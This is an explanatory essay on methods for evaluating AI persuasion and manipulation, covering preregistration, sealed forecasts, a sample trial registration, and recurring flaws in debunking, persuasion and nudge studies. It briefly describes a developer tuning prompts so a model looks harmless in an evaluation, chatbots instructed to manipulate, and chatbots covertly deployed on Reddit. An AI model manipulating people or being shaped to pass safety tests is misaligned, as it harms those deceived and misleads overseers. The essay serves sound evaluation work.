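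To show how much the choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of a recently seen number to pull a person's next estimate towards it. The 2,430 versions of the experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the likely answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where 0 means no pull and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as proof that the finding was robust.

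Vaccaro presents the demonstration only as an illustration. It shows what a researcher could do, but doesn't measure how often researchers do it. Some of the spread also reflects real differences between models and between questions, which a good study should detect.

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registering an experiment brings little benefit when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that expense used to discourage people from searching for a version that worked, so something else now has to. Publishing the code does not solve this problem, because the final code does not show which versions were tried before it.

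A researcher could still try many prompts and models first and register only the one that worked best. Vaccaro's template therefore includes questions about how many prompts and models the researcher tried during development and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. A dishonest researcher can leave out earlier attempts, but the false statement would then be on record. A researcher can also register a whole set of models and prompts and the rule for combining their results, then report all of them.

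In manipulation trials with human participants, recruiting people is slow, but an evaluator can try hundreds of prompts on simulated users beforehand. Searching for the most persuasive prompt is legitimate if the evaluator then tests it on new people, because a prompt that did well in the search by luck has no advantage with them. The search is even desirable if the evaluator wants to know what a malicious user could get the model to do. But a developer could search just as hard for a prompt that makes the model look harmless, and the final trial would look just as sound. The registration should therefore include what the search was selecting for.

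### Sealing the model's forecasts

A trial can test both prediction and influence if the model's forecasts are fixed in advance. Before software decides who gets a message, the model records the probability that each person would reject the claim if nobody contacted them. The forecast has to assume no contact, because a forecast of what people will say after hearing from the model would mix the two skills.

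The evaluator then seals the file by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the contents. Changing any forecast would change the string, so anyone who later receives the file can check that it is the original. The forecasts stay private, which matters when they describe what named residents are likely to believe. If people join the trial over several weeks, the evaluator can seal a new file for each batch.

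A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (f − y)²

Here f is the forecast probability that a person rejects the claim, and y is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Lower scores are better. If 40 per cent of people reject the claim, a forecaster who says 0.4 for everyone scores 0.24 without knowing anything about any individual. A model that scores 0.18 has a quarter less error.

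The model's forecasts should be scored only on people who received no message. Suppose the model correctly forecasts that 75 per cent of the people it chose would reject the claim if left alone, and its message then raises the rate to 80 per cent. Scoring the forecasts on people who got the message would make them look 5 points too low. The fairest test also includes people picked at random. The model chose the others because it expected them all to reject the claim, so its forecasts for them are nearly alike and provide little evidence of how well it can tell who would reject the claim and who wouldn't.

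### A sample registration

The registration below is for the four-cell experiment, which compares people the model selected with people selected at random, and randomly assigns whether each person receives their message.

1. Question: does the chatbot's message make the residents it chooses more likely to reject the claim that their tap water is safe?
2. Model: an attached file gives the exact version, settings and prompts, and the number of prompts tried in development. If the company changes the model, recruitment stops and the analysis covers everyone assigned by then.
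3. People: software draws 2,450 adults at random from a panel of residents who have agreed to take part in studies of this kind. From the rest of the panel, the model picks the 2,450 it considers most likely to reject the claim.
4. Messages: a new session of the model, which does not know who picked whom, writes each of the 4,900 people a message arguing that the water is unsafe.
5. Forecasts: the model records the probability that each person would reject the claim without any contact. The evaluator publishes the file's hash before assignment.
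6. Assignment: within each group, software randomly selects half the people to receive their message. The others receive nothing.
7. Primary outcome: seven days later, a survey firm that does not know who got a message asks everyone whether the tap water is safe to drink. "No" counts as rejection.
8. Primary analysis: among people the model chose, the rejection rate with the message minus the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval and a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. People stay in their assigned group whether or not they open the message.
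9. Secondary analyses: the same difference among people picked at random; the difference between chosen and random people who got no message; and the Brier score among random people who got no message. The interaction is exploratory.
10. Exclusions: none after assignment. The evaluator also reports how far the result could move if everyone who failed to answer had accepted the claim, or had rejected it.
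11. Stopping: the survey closes 14 days after the messages go out. Nobody compares the groups before then.
12. Action: the developer releases the model only if the top of the confidence interval in the primary analysis is below 10 percentage points.
13. Aftercare: when the survey closes, the evaluator tells everyone who got a message what it was and gives them the water company's test results.

If nine in ten people answer the survey, each cell will contain about 1,100 answers. That is enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 75 to 80 per cent, but too few for an interaction of that size, so the plan calls the interaction analysis exploratory. The baseline here is the half who receive no message, but an evaluator who wants to measure only the effect of the argument about water could send that half a message on an unrelated topic.

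The evaluator may have to change the plan, for instance if a burst water main in the second week makes the survey question useless. They can do so provided they report what changed, when and why, and whether anyone had seen results by then.

### Does preregistration work?

Much of the evidence on preregistration comes from other fields. Vaccaro cites psychology studies in which preregistered work tended to report smaller effects and more null results. We would expect this if preregistration curbs selective reporting, but researchers who preregister may also differ from those who don't.

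Economics offers a sharper comparison because its main registry lets researchers register a trial without explaining how they will analyse it. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan, a detailed statement of which hypotheses the researchers would test and how.

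The researchers looked for p-hacking, which means adjusting or selecting analyses until a result becomes significant. One sign is too many results just past the significance threshold and too few just short of it. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour significant results. But articles with a pre-analysis plan showed less of both around the 5 per cent threshold.

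This is a correlation, and careful researchers may simply be more likely to write plans. The tests also cannot distinguish p-hacking from publication bias, and they do not detect distortion far from the threshold. An article counted as preregistered if its authors registered before the trial ended. Requiring registration before the trial began would have left only 29 articles. Brodeur and colleagues call their study exploratory because they cannot prove that they posted their plan before starting the analysis. They also warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory.

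Even so, the result makes sense, because researchers who register only that a trial "will measure persuasion" can choose any of the 20 analyses in the earlier example, while a full plan limits them to one.

A prominent claim in favour of preregistration has been discredited. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings in social science replicated at a high rate when researchers used rigorous methods, including preregistration. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected that the project had not set out to study replicability, and that the team had not preregistered the relevant analyses, despite claiming to. A 2023 blog post, *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, relays Bak-Coleman's account that a week after he and his colleague asked, the team still could not say whether a registration covered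 the analyses.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes reviewing it for the journal's investigation and quotes the retraction notice. The notice's criticisms include "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data", which preregistration should prevent.

According to Hill (2024), in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*, the authors responded, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." They said they would revise and resubmit the paper. A commenter under Jessica's post, writing as one of the critics, disputed this account. The commenter said that the editors had only allowed for the possibility of a new paper, and that the problem was more than a mistake because the published version had obscured the study's original purpose.

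The retraction removes some evidence for preregistration but is not evidence against it. It also gives readers a reason to check claims that a study was preregistered. Evaluators can make this easy by listing each planned analysis next to its result, as Salvi and colleagues did with a table of registered hypotheses in their e-book study.

However, registering a plan does not fix a bad design. An evaluator could register a comparison between the people the model messaged and the whole population, carry it out faithfully, and still mistake a selection effect for influence.

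### Deciding in advance what a result will trigger

A developer should decide how much influence is too much before seeing the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to set the limit just above them. Statistical significance can't replace this limit, because it depends on the sample size as well as the size of the effect. With 100,000 people in each group, a rise of half a percentage point would be significant, while a trial with 100 in each could easily miss a rise of ten points.

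The limit should therefore be in percentage points, and the plan must specify whether an uncertain result allows or blocks release. Suppose the limit is 10 points. The sample registration requires the top of the confidence interval to be below 10, so an estimate of 5 with an interval from 1.5 to 8.5 would pass. With only 100 people per group, even an estimate of zero would fail, because the interval would reach about 12. This requirement gives the developer a reason to run a large trial. If the rule instead blocked release only when the bottom of the interval was above 10, a small, noisy trial would be the easiest way to get a model approved.

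Google DeepMind's safety policy is built around thresholds called critical capability levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the policy, describes them as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one for harmful manipulation that September. The April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* treats manipulation as a misuse risk, in which someone deliberately uses a highly manipulative model to cause large-scale harm. That version also added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear at lower levels of capability.

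Google DeepMind tests its models against the manipulation threshold. The harmful manipulation section of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment against the critical level and independent external testing. The report also has separate assessments against tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for loss of control, but not for manipulation.

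King describes the manipulation threshold, which the company calls exploratory, as covering models that someone could misuse to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors" in ways that could lead to severe harm. That description doesn't include a limit in percentage points or a baseline, and the company's own experiments show how much both matter. Suppose the limit were a 20-point increase in the share of people who cross to the other side of an issue. The Gemini 3 Pro chatbot told to manipulate would exceed it only in finance when compared with the information cards, and in no domain when compared with the same model without that instruction.

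## Which errors recur in published studies of AI persuasion?

Persuasion research has several recurring flaws that preregistration cannot fix. A control group removes some of them, but others can make even a randomised trial misleading.

### Beliefs that would have fallen anyway

To study debunking, researchers need people who believe something doubtful, so they select people who give high belief ratings. Regression to the mean then brings many of those ratings down without any help from a chatbot. The size of the fall depends on the reliability of the ratings, which is the correlation between two ratings by the same people when nothing has changed in between:

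expected second rating = average + reliability × (first rating − average)

Suppose a population's average rating is 50 and the reliability is 0.8. People who first answer 80 will average 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74 the second time, so a chatbot with no effect would seem to have cut their belief by 6 points. People who start at 60 would drop by 2 points and people who start at 100 by 10. The chatbot would therefore look most effective with the firmest believers.

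Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used a control group to deal with this. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered 50 or more. They randomly assigned some to three rounds of conversation with the model, which argued against the theory, and the rest to a similar conversation about a neutral topic. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

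In the first of two studies, belief fell by 21.4 per cent in the debunking group and by 1.0 per cent in the control group. In the second, the falls were 19.4 and 2.9 per cent. After adjustment for starting belief, the effects in the two studies were 16.8 and 12.3 points. Regression to the mean was therefore a minor problem for the main result. One likely reason is that the cut-off at 50 excluded only 3.5 per cent of those who completed the first ratings in the first study. Another is that people rated the same sentence twice in one session, and many probably remembered their first answer.

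Singling out high ratings mattered more for the claim that the conversations also weakened belief in theories nobody had discussed. Participants in the first study rated 15 popular theories at the start. In the control group, the average rating of all 15 rose by 1.64 points, but ratings of the theories each person had initially rated above 50 fell by 3.32 points. The same people gave both sets of ratings in the same session, so the fall came from selecting their high ratings. The corresponding fall in the debunking group was 9.39 points, of which only about 6 were due to the conversation. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the chatbot with the whole fall.

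Researchers should also be careful before concluding that a chatbot works best on committed believers. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Conversations with a fact-checking AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than a control conversation did, and the strongest deniers showed the largest decreases. But regression to the mean would also produce larger decreases among the strongest deniers, even if the AI had the same effect on everyone. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to test whether the difference in belief change between the AI and control groups grows as starting belief rises.

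*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports tests of whether the AI's effect varied with starting belief in conspiracy theories about the first attempt on Donald Trump's life and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In the Trump experiment, the effect did not detectably vary with starting belief. In the Kirk experiment, the AI reduced belief by about 1.6 points more for every additional 10 points of starting belief (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 3.0).

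Regression can also distort comparisons between chatbots. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why the debunking conversations work. Their first experiment compared eight versions of the procedure and had no untreated group. Regression should affect all eight about equally, so it cancels when one version's result is subtracted from another's, but not when one is divided by another. Suppose belief falls by 12 points with one version and 7 with another, and 2 points of each fall are regression. The second version is then half as effective as the first (5 points against 10), but dividing the raw falls gives 58 per cent. Their second experiment added a control group that chatted about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system.

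If researchers can't use a control group, they can select people on one rating and use a second rating, taken on another day, as the baseline. Much of the regression to the mean then happens before the conversation with the chatbot begins.

### A correction and a second look at the transcripts

*Science* published an expression of concern about inconsistent screening in the 2024 study. Phelan also reports that an error in merging code had introduced stray rows into the public dataset. The researchers posted corrected data in September 2026, in an update to Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract, and the reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent. The more detailed figures here come from the 2024 version, so some may have changed slightly.

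Replication with new participants is more reassuring. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

The chatbot could still have pushed some people the other way without this showing in the average. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report that, in their own analysis of the study's transcripts, resistance was central among the people most invested in their theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one told it, "I can't argue with a computer." Wardle and colleagues warn that the conversations may have reinforced some of these people's beliefs.

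The experiment's results partly fit this account. Among participants who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, the effect was only 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. A statistical search for subgroups found none in which the chatbot was likely to have raised belief on average. But a subgroup's average can fall while some of its members become more convinced, so the search doesn't rule out that the chatbot raised belief in some people.

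An angry transcript doesn't show that a debunking chatbot hardened someone's belief, because it shows how they felt about the chatbot and not what they would have believed without it. Even a higher belief rating afterwards is weak evidence. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) found that among users of a public website where anyone could try the chatbot, 61 per cent became less certain of their theory and 17 per cent became more certain. The website had no control group, so some of that 17 per cent may just have moved the slider slightly differently the second time. In a randomised study, researchers could compare the share of people whose ratings rose after the debunking chatbot with the share whose ratings rose after a neutral conversation. If the first share was larger, the chatbot must have hardened some people's beliefs.

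Wardle and colleagues also object that an experiment cannot hold the treatment constant when every conversation is different. But random assignment gives a valid estimate of the effect of talking to a given model with given instructions, even when the conversations vary. That estimate does not show which part of the conversation caused the effect.

### Agreement counted as persuasion

A well-randomised study can still report a number that includes people who needed no persuading. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Americans took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. About a fifth of them worked alone. The others discussed each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, and the most successful human persuaders won a bonus. Persuaders were randomly assigned to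 argue for the right or wrong answer on each question.

The main measure, which the researchers call compliance, was the share of answers that matched the persuader's side. Compliance was 67.5 per cent with the AI persuader and 59.9 per cent with human persuaders. For the AI, it was 88.6 per cent when it argued for the right answer and 45.7 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. These figures make the AI look almost twice as persuasive when it argues for the right answer.

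However, people who worked alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right, so many of those who "complied" with a truthful persuader would have chosen the same answer anyway. The compliance analysis leaves out the solo group, though Schoenegger and colleagues use it in a separate analysis of accuracy.

| Persuader argued for | Correct when alone | Correct with a human | Correct with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
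| The right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| The wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

The AI raised the share of correct answers by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered that share by 15.1 points when it argued against the truth. The apparent advantage of truth therefore disappears, as the AI's effect was slightly larger when it misled people, though the difference was not statistically significant.

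The comparison between AI and humans is still valid because the direction of persuasion was random, which makes the baseline for overall compliance 50 per cent in both groups. The AI's lead of 7.6 points therefore needs no correction, but the ratio between the two does. The AI raised compliance 17.5 points above the baseline and the humans raised it 9.9 points, so the AI's effect was about 1.8 times as large. Dividing the raw compliance rates, 67.5 and 59.9 per cent, would suggest that the AI was only 13 per cent more persuasive.

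The effects on correct answers are smaller than 17.5 points, probably because of how the researchers scored forecasts. At least three of each person's ten questions asked about events two weeks away. To score compliance, the researchers treated the recent trend as the right answer, since persuaders had seen only that. To score correctness, they used the actual outcome, which went against the trend on 4 of the 18 forecasting questions. When a persuader won someone over to the trend on one of those four, the answer counted as compliant but incorrect.

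The solo group is also an imperfect control. Its members could move on after 20 seconds, while everyone with a persuader had to spend at least two minutes on each question. If the extra thinking time alone raises accuracy by t points, the AI raises accuracy by 12.2 − t points when it argues for the right answer and lowers it by 15.1 + t points when it argues for the wrong one. The 27.3-point gap between the two directions does not depend on t. Schoenegger and colleagues could have fixed this by making the solo group wait as well, or by giving its members someone to chat with about an unrelated subject.

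### A public signal taken for a belief

Researchers running field experiments on social media often have no survey answers, so they count something visible instead. In an experiment that became public in 2025, University of Zurich researchers deployed chatbots on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where posters award deltas to replies that change their minds. Wardle and colleagues point out that the researchers did this without permission and against the forum's terms of use.

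In experiments on this forum, the deltas a chatbot receives do not directly show what it caused. Each one looks like the chatbot's work because it couldn't exist without the chatbot's reply, but the poster might otherwise have given a delta to somebody else who made the same argument an hour later. Suppose a chatbot replies to 1,000 posts and receives deltas on 100 of them. Without it, 300 of the posters would have awarded a delta to someone, and with it 320 do. The chatbot appears to have changed 100 minds, but only 20 more posters report changing their mind than would have without it.

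Comparing the chatbot's success rate with that of ordinary forum members also introduces a selection effect. Members choose which posts to answer, often after other replies have arrived. A chatbot that answers different posts at different times reaches people who are more or less ready to change their minds than those the members reach. Because deltas are public, a poster may also award one out of courtesy.

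Consent affects what such an experiment can measure. People who don't know about a study can't adjust their behaviour to suit it, which is an advantage over a survey. But researchers who conceal the study can't ask people privately what they believed before the reply and a month after it. A better design would recruit forum members who agree to take part in an experiment at some unannounced time, and withhold the chatbot's replies from a control group. The researchers would then count deltas awarded to anyone in the discussion and ask each poster privately what they now think.

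### Answers meant to please

Someone who has just spent eight minutes hearing why a theory is false may lower their rating of it out of politeness to the researchers. A control group that chats about pets doesn't remove this error, because its members have no reason to think that anyone wants their rating to change.

A direct test is to tell some participants the aim and see whether the effect grows. *Just the Facts* did this in one version of the conversation by telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Costello and colleagues report that the debunking effect was robust to the disclosure, which counts against a large role for politeness. But people in the standard version could probably work out the aim once the AI began to argue. The warning may also have put some people on their guard while encouraging others to oblige, and the two reactions could cancel out.

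The researchers planned for 150 people in each altered version, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change that halved the effect. The version with the warning ended up with 132, so the test could also easily have missed a smaller change.

Another version of the experiment offers stronger evidence that politeness doesn't explain the whole effect. The researchers told the AI to persuade people without using evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. The AI still said that the theory was false, so participants who only wanted to oblige would have known just as well how to respond. Yet this was the only change that substantially reduced the effect. Politeness might still explain whatever effect remained.

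The follow-ups in the 2024 study support the same conclusion. Belief in the discussed theory did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and surveys ten days and two months later. If participants had lowered their ratings only to be polite, they would have had to do so again in both later surveys to produce this result.

Researchers can also make it financially costly for participants to please them. Schoenegger and colleagues paid bonuses to the quiz takers with the most correct answers, so anyone who chose a wrong answer as a favour to the persuader reduced their chance of winning £10. Donations of real money work similarly. This is harder to do for beliefs about conspiracy theories, because participants would have to accept somebody's ruling on which answer is correct.

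### Who leaves, and when

A study of AI persuasion can lose most of its recruits without biasing the comparison between groups. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* began with 3,988 people and analysed 1,290. The largest group excluded was 1,828 people who had not described a conspiracy belief. They were excluded for what they wrote before the AI said anything, so the conversation can't have caused their removal. But exclusions like these limit who the result applies to.

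People who leave after the conversation begins are a bigger problem, because the chatbot may have caused them to leave. In the same experiment, 38 people gave no final rating. The first study of 2024 lost 1.8 per cent of participants, and Costello and colleagues found no evidence that dropout differed between the two groups.

Only 1.8 per cent of the sample dropped out, so a test for unequal dropout rates between groups had little chance of detecting a difference, and passing it is weak reassurance. The low dropout rate is itself reassuring, though. The control group was 40 per cent of the sample, so even if every dropout had been in it, only about 4.5 per cent of its answers would be missing (1.8 / 0.4). If each missing answer differed from the rest by the full 100 points of the scale, the group's average would move by about 4.5 points, far less than the 16.8-point effect.

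More participants drop out when researchers follow them up. In the 2024 study, 14 per cent did not complete the later surveys. When the researchers assumed that all of these people had returned to their original belief, they still found a lasting reduction of 12.7 points. This check is useful, but it doesn't cover the worst case, because some of the missing people might have become more convinced than they were at the start.

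The public website lacked these safeguards. It had over 30,000 visitors, and Dollman reports that the vast majority did not finish the conversation. Around a third of those who finished withheld their data, and he suspects that the most distrustful people were most likely to do so. If people who were annoyed by the chatbot also left or withheld their answers more often, the recorded fall in belief would be too large. Nobody can calculate by how much, because the missing visitors left no final rating.

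### What the first rating does

The first rating can influence what follows, and so can anything participants do before it. In the first 2024 study, people rated 15 conspiracy theories before naming their own. The researchers worried that the list might have reminded people of theories they would not otherwise have mentioned, so they dropped it for the second study. They also reworded the request for a theory. The share of people who named a theory and believed it fell from 72.2 to 64.6 per cent, and the chatbot's effect fell from 16.8 to 12.3 points. Dropping the list may have contributed to both declines, but the studies also recruited different people and differed in other ways, so comparing them can't show how much.

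*Just the Facts* tested the procedure more directly in two versions. In the original, people wrote out their evidence before rating their belief. Writing might have made them more certain, or exposed gaps that lowered their rating before the AI began. In one version, people therefore rated their belief first.

The other version changed the sentence that people rated by leaving out their specific evidence. The AI's original summary often included that evidence, so a lower rating might mean only that a participant had stopped believing one piece of it. For example, someone who learns why the flag moved could give a lower rating to "The moon landing was faked, because the flag waves in the footage" while remaining just as sure that the landing was faked. The debunking effect persisted under both changes, so the wording of the sentence or the timing of the rating is unlikely to have produced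 most of it.

Every participant in these versions still gave a rating before talking to the AI. The researchers needed that rating to confirm that people believed the theory, so they could not skip it for half the sample. They could have collected it weeks earlier, in a survey that seemed unrelated. That would have weakened both participants' memory of their first answer and their wish to stay consistent with it.

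### The ends of the scale

A scale that stops at 100 can't show that someone who already answered 100 has become more certain. Suppose 100 people all start at 100. A chatbot persuades half of them to come down by 10 points and annoys the other half so much that they would go up by 10 if they could. These changes should cancel out, but the measured average falls by 5 points because the scale records only the falls. A control group doesn't correct this, because the annoyance happens only in the chatbot group.

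Dollman's data suggest that the problem is common. On the website, 9 per cent of users answered 100 both before and after the conversation, the most common pair of answers. Another 6 per cent answered 0 both times, so they had no belief for the chatbot to reduce. A further 3 per cent answered 50 twice. Some of them may have been unsure, but the slider started at 50, so anyone who clicked through without moving it gave the same answers. A study that admits everyone at 50 or above would count these people as believers whom the chatbot failed to move, making its effect look smaller.

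Researchers can also miss an effect when most people start near the bottom of a scale. In the 2024 study, researchers asked people whether they would join a protest in support of their theory. The conversation did not significantly reduce this intention, but few people had meant to protest beforehand, and the researchers note that the intention may have had no room to fall.

A slider with no starting position prevents people from answering 50 by leaving it untouched. Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for or against a theory and admitted only people whose belief in it was between 25 and 75. This left room for belief to move either way but excluded committed believers. To study them, a researcher could ask several questions that few people answer at the extreme, such as how much they would bet on the theory.

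### Why studies disagree about AI and human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined studies that directly compared messages from AI models with messages from people. The average difference in persuasiveness was negligible and not statistically significant, and remained so without the studies that had not passed peer review.

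They estimated that I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, was 76 per cent. The variance between results was therefore about four times what chance alone would produce (1 / (1 − 0.76)). An average near zero could combine settings where AI clearly does better with others where people do. That average is therefore compatible with the 7.6-point lead in the quiz study and the leads of 4 to 8 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found over human persuaders.

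I² measures how much of the variation between studies' results reflects differences that would persist if each study were repeated with more people. It doesn't measure how large those differences are or what causes them. They could come from the models, the topics, the human opponents or the length of the messages. They could also come from flawed methods, because a bias built into a study's design remains however many people take part.

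Some biases largely cancel when a study compares AI with people. If both groups start with the same high ratings, regression to the mean lowers them equally. But dropout biases the comparison if participants abandon slow human partners more often than fast chatbots, and politeness biases it if they are more eager to oblige a person than a machine. Combining more studies makes the average more precise but doesn't remove these biases, so meta-analysts need to record how each study handled them before attributing variation in results to AI.

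## Why did published nudge effects shrink when they were checked?

Research on nudges shows how much a bias shared by many studies can inflate their combined result. A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term in 2008, add that a nudge must not significantly change people's economic incentives. Enrolling employees in a pension scheme they are free to leave is a nudge, and so is putting fruit at eye level in a canteen.

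An AI assistant can nudge people without arguing for anything. Suppose a resident asks one to order the week's groceries, and it adds bottled water to the basket by default or lists an expensive brand first. The resident can still remove the water or scroll down. An evaluator would find no persuasive arguments in the conversation, so to detect the nudge's effect they would have to compare what these residents buy with what others buy when the assistant does neither.

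### A medium effect that nearly vanished

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects from about 200 studies. They expressed each one as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the nudged group and the control group divided by the standard deviation. The average was 0.43, usually classed as small to medium. If half of people would choose an option anyway, a d of 0.43 means that roughly 70 per cent choose it when nudged. (The first version of the paper gave 0.45. According to the blog post *How effective is nudging? #3*, the researchers then revised 50 effect sizes and dropped a few that came from a retracted study.)

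If studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, the published average will be too high. This is a selection effect on studies rather than people. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up of a service from 25 to 27 per cent, and many teams test it with 500 people per group. Estimates from groups this small vary so much by chance that only those above about 5.4 percentage points are statistically significant. About one team in nine gets such a result, and if only those teams publish, the published average is just under 7 points. With 10,000 people per group, nine teams in ten get a significant result and the published average is 2.1 points, close to the true effect of 2 points.

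One of the two main ways statisticians correct for publication bias is with a selection model, which uses the shortage of results just below the significance threshold to estimate how much less often non-significant results are published. Suppose journals contain 60 significant results averaging 8 points and 10 non-significant ones averaging 1 point, for an overall average of 7. If non-significant results are published a tenth as often as significant ones, those 10 represent 100, and the corrected average is (60 × 8 + 100 × 1) / 160, or about 3.6 points.

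The other method uses the fact that small studies need large effects to reach significance. It fits a line through all the results:

estimated effect = a + b × standard error

The standard error is large in small studies and would be zero in an infinitely large one, so the intercept a is the corrected effect. In the nudge data the slope b was 2.10, so an increase of 0.1 in the standard error went with an increase of 0.21 in d. But small studies may find larger effects because the nudges they test really do work better. A face-to-face nudge, for instance, is expensive to test on many people and may work better than a letter.

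*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) ran both kinds of model on Mertens and colleagues' data and averaged the results, giving more weight to models that predicted the data better.

| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected, all estimates | Corrected, most precise estimate from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
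| Information, such as comparisons with neighbours | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For all nudges together, Maier and colleagues' corrected data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one, so they didn't settle whether nudges work on average. The most precise estimates alone weakly favoured an effect. There was strong evidence against an average effect for information nudges, but the evidence was inconclusive for structure nudges, the kind an AI assistant uses when it fills a basket or orders a list. Effects also varied in every category of nudge, so some nudges may work even where the average is near zero, though the paper's title is easy to misread as saying that nudges don't work.

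Other corrections gave similar averages. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08, but they thought researchers could still expect large effects from defaults.

Mertens and colleagues had looked for publication bias themselves. They reported that the true effect was probably smaller than their average, but that the data only partly supported the assumption of severe bias. According to *How effective is nudging? #3*, they accepted in their published reply to the critics that publication bias was a problem in the field.

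### Why the corrected average is still in dispute

Two further analyses of the same data came out in September 2026. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) allowed for both selective publication and p-hacking. Cai, Pernoud and Xu estimated that results that were not both significant and positive were published at 8.3 per cent of the rate of those that were. Their corrected average was 0.17, with a standard error of 0.13. This implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.43, which includes both zero and the original average.

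P-hacking may have made this literature more accurate. When a researcher adjusts an analysis until a nearly significant result becomes significant, a modest estimate gets published where otherwise only larger ones would. Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking removed about half of the bias that selective publication alone would have caused. They stress that p-hacking is still undesirable because it also produces false positives.

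The corrections that produced the near-zero averages assume that true effects follow a bell curve. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges that assumption. Ninety-one per cent of the observed effects are positive, most of them small and a few very large. A bell curve centred near zero can fit that pattern only if a great many negative results are missing. But the pattern would also arise if most nudges worked slightly, a few worked very well and hardly any backfired. The objection is a good one, because we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

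The blog's alternative averages only the positive true effects implied by the critics' models, which gives 0.26 for one model and 0.44 for another. This is less useful for planning, because an evaluator who doesn't know in advance which nudges will work can't count on picking one with a positive effect. If true effects were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive ones would average 0.40 even though the average effect of all nudges was zero.

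Some critics think any single average is meaningless. In the Data Colada blog post *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) looked up the studies behind the most extreme results. The largest effect on food choices, a d of 3.08, came from a study in which cafeteria customers ate more pasta when they were served 50 per cent more. The smallest came from moving vegetarian dishes to a separate part of a menu. They also found selection in the meta-analysis itself. A trial of bedtime text messages for 46 teenagers had found no overall effect, but the pooled data included only a significant result for its 20 white participants. The meta-analysts had asked for the other participants' results and received no answer.

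### Every trial that two government teams ran

A better way to check for publication bias is to use a complete set of trials. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the results of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services. One unit worked with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. A typical trial tested whether a redesigned letter or email led more people to do something, such as re-enrol in a savings plan. The researchers compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. Some details below come from their 2020 working paper.

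| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Average take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect of a nudge | +8.7 points | +1.4 points |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median smallest effect detectable with 80% power | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

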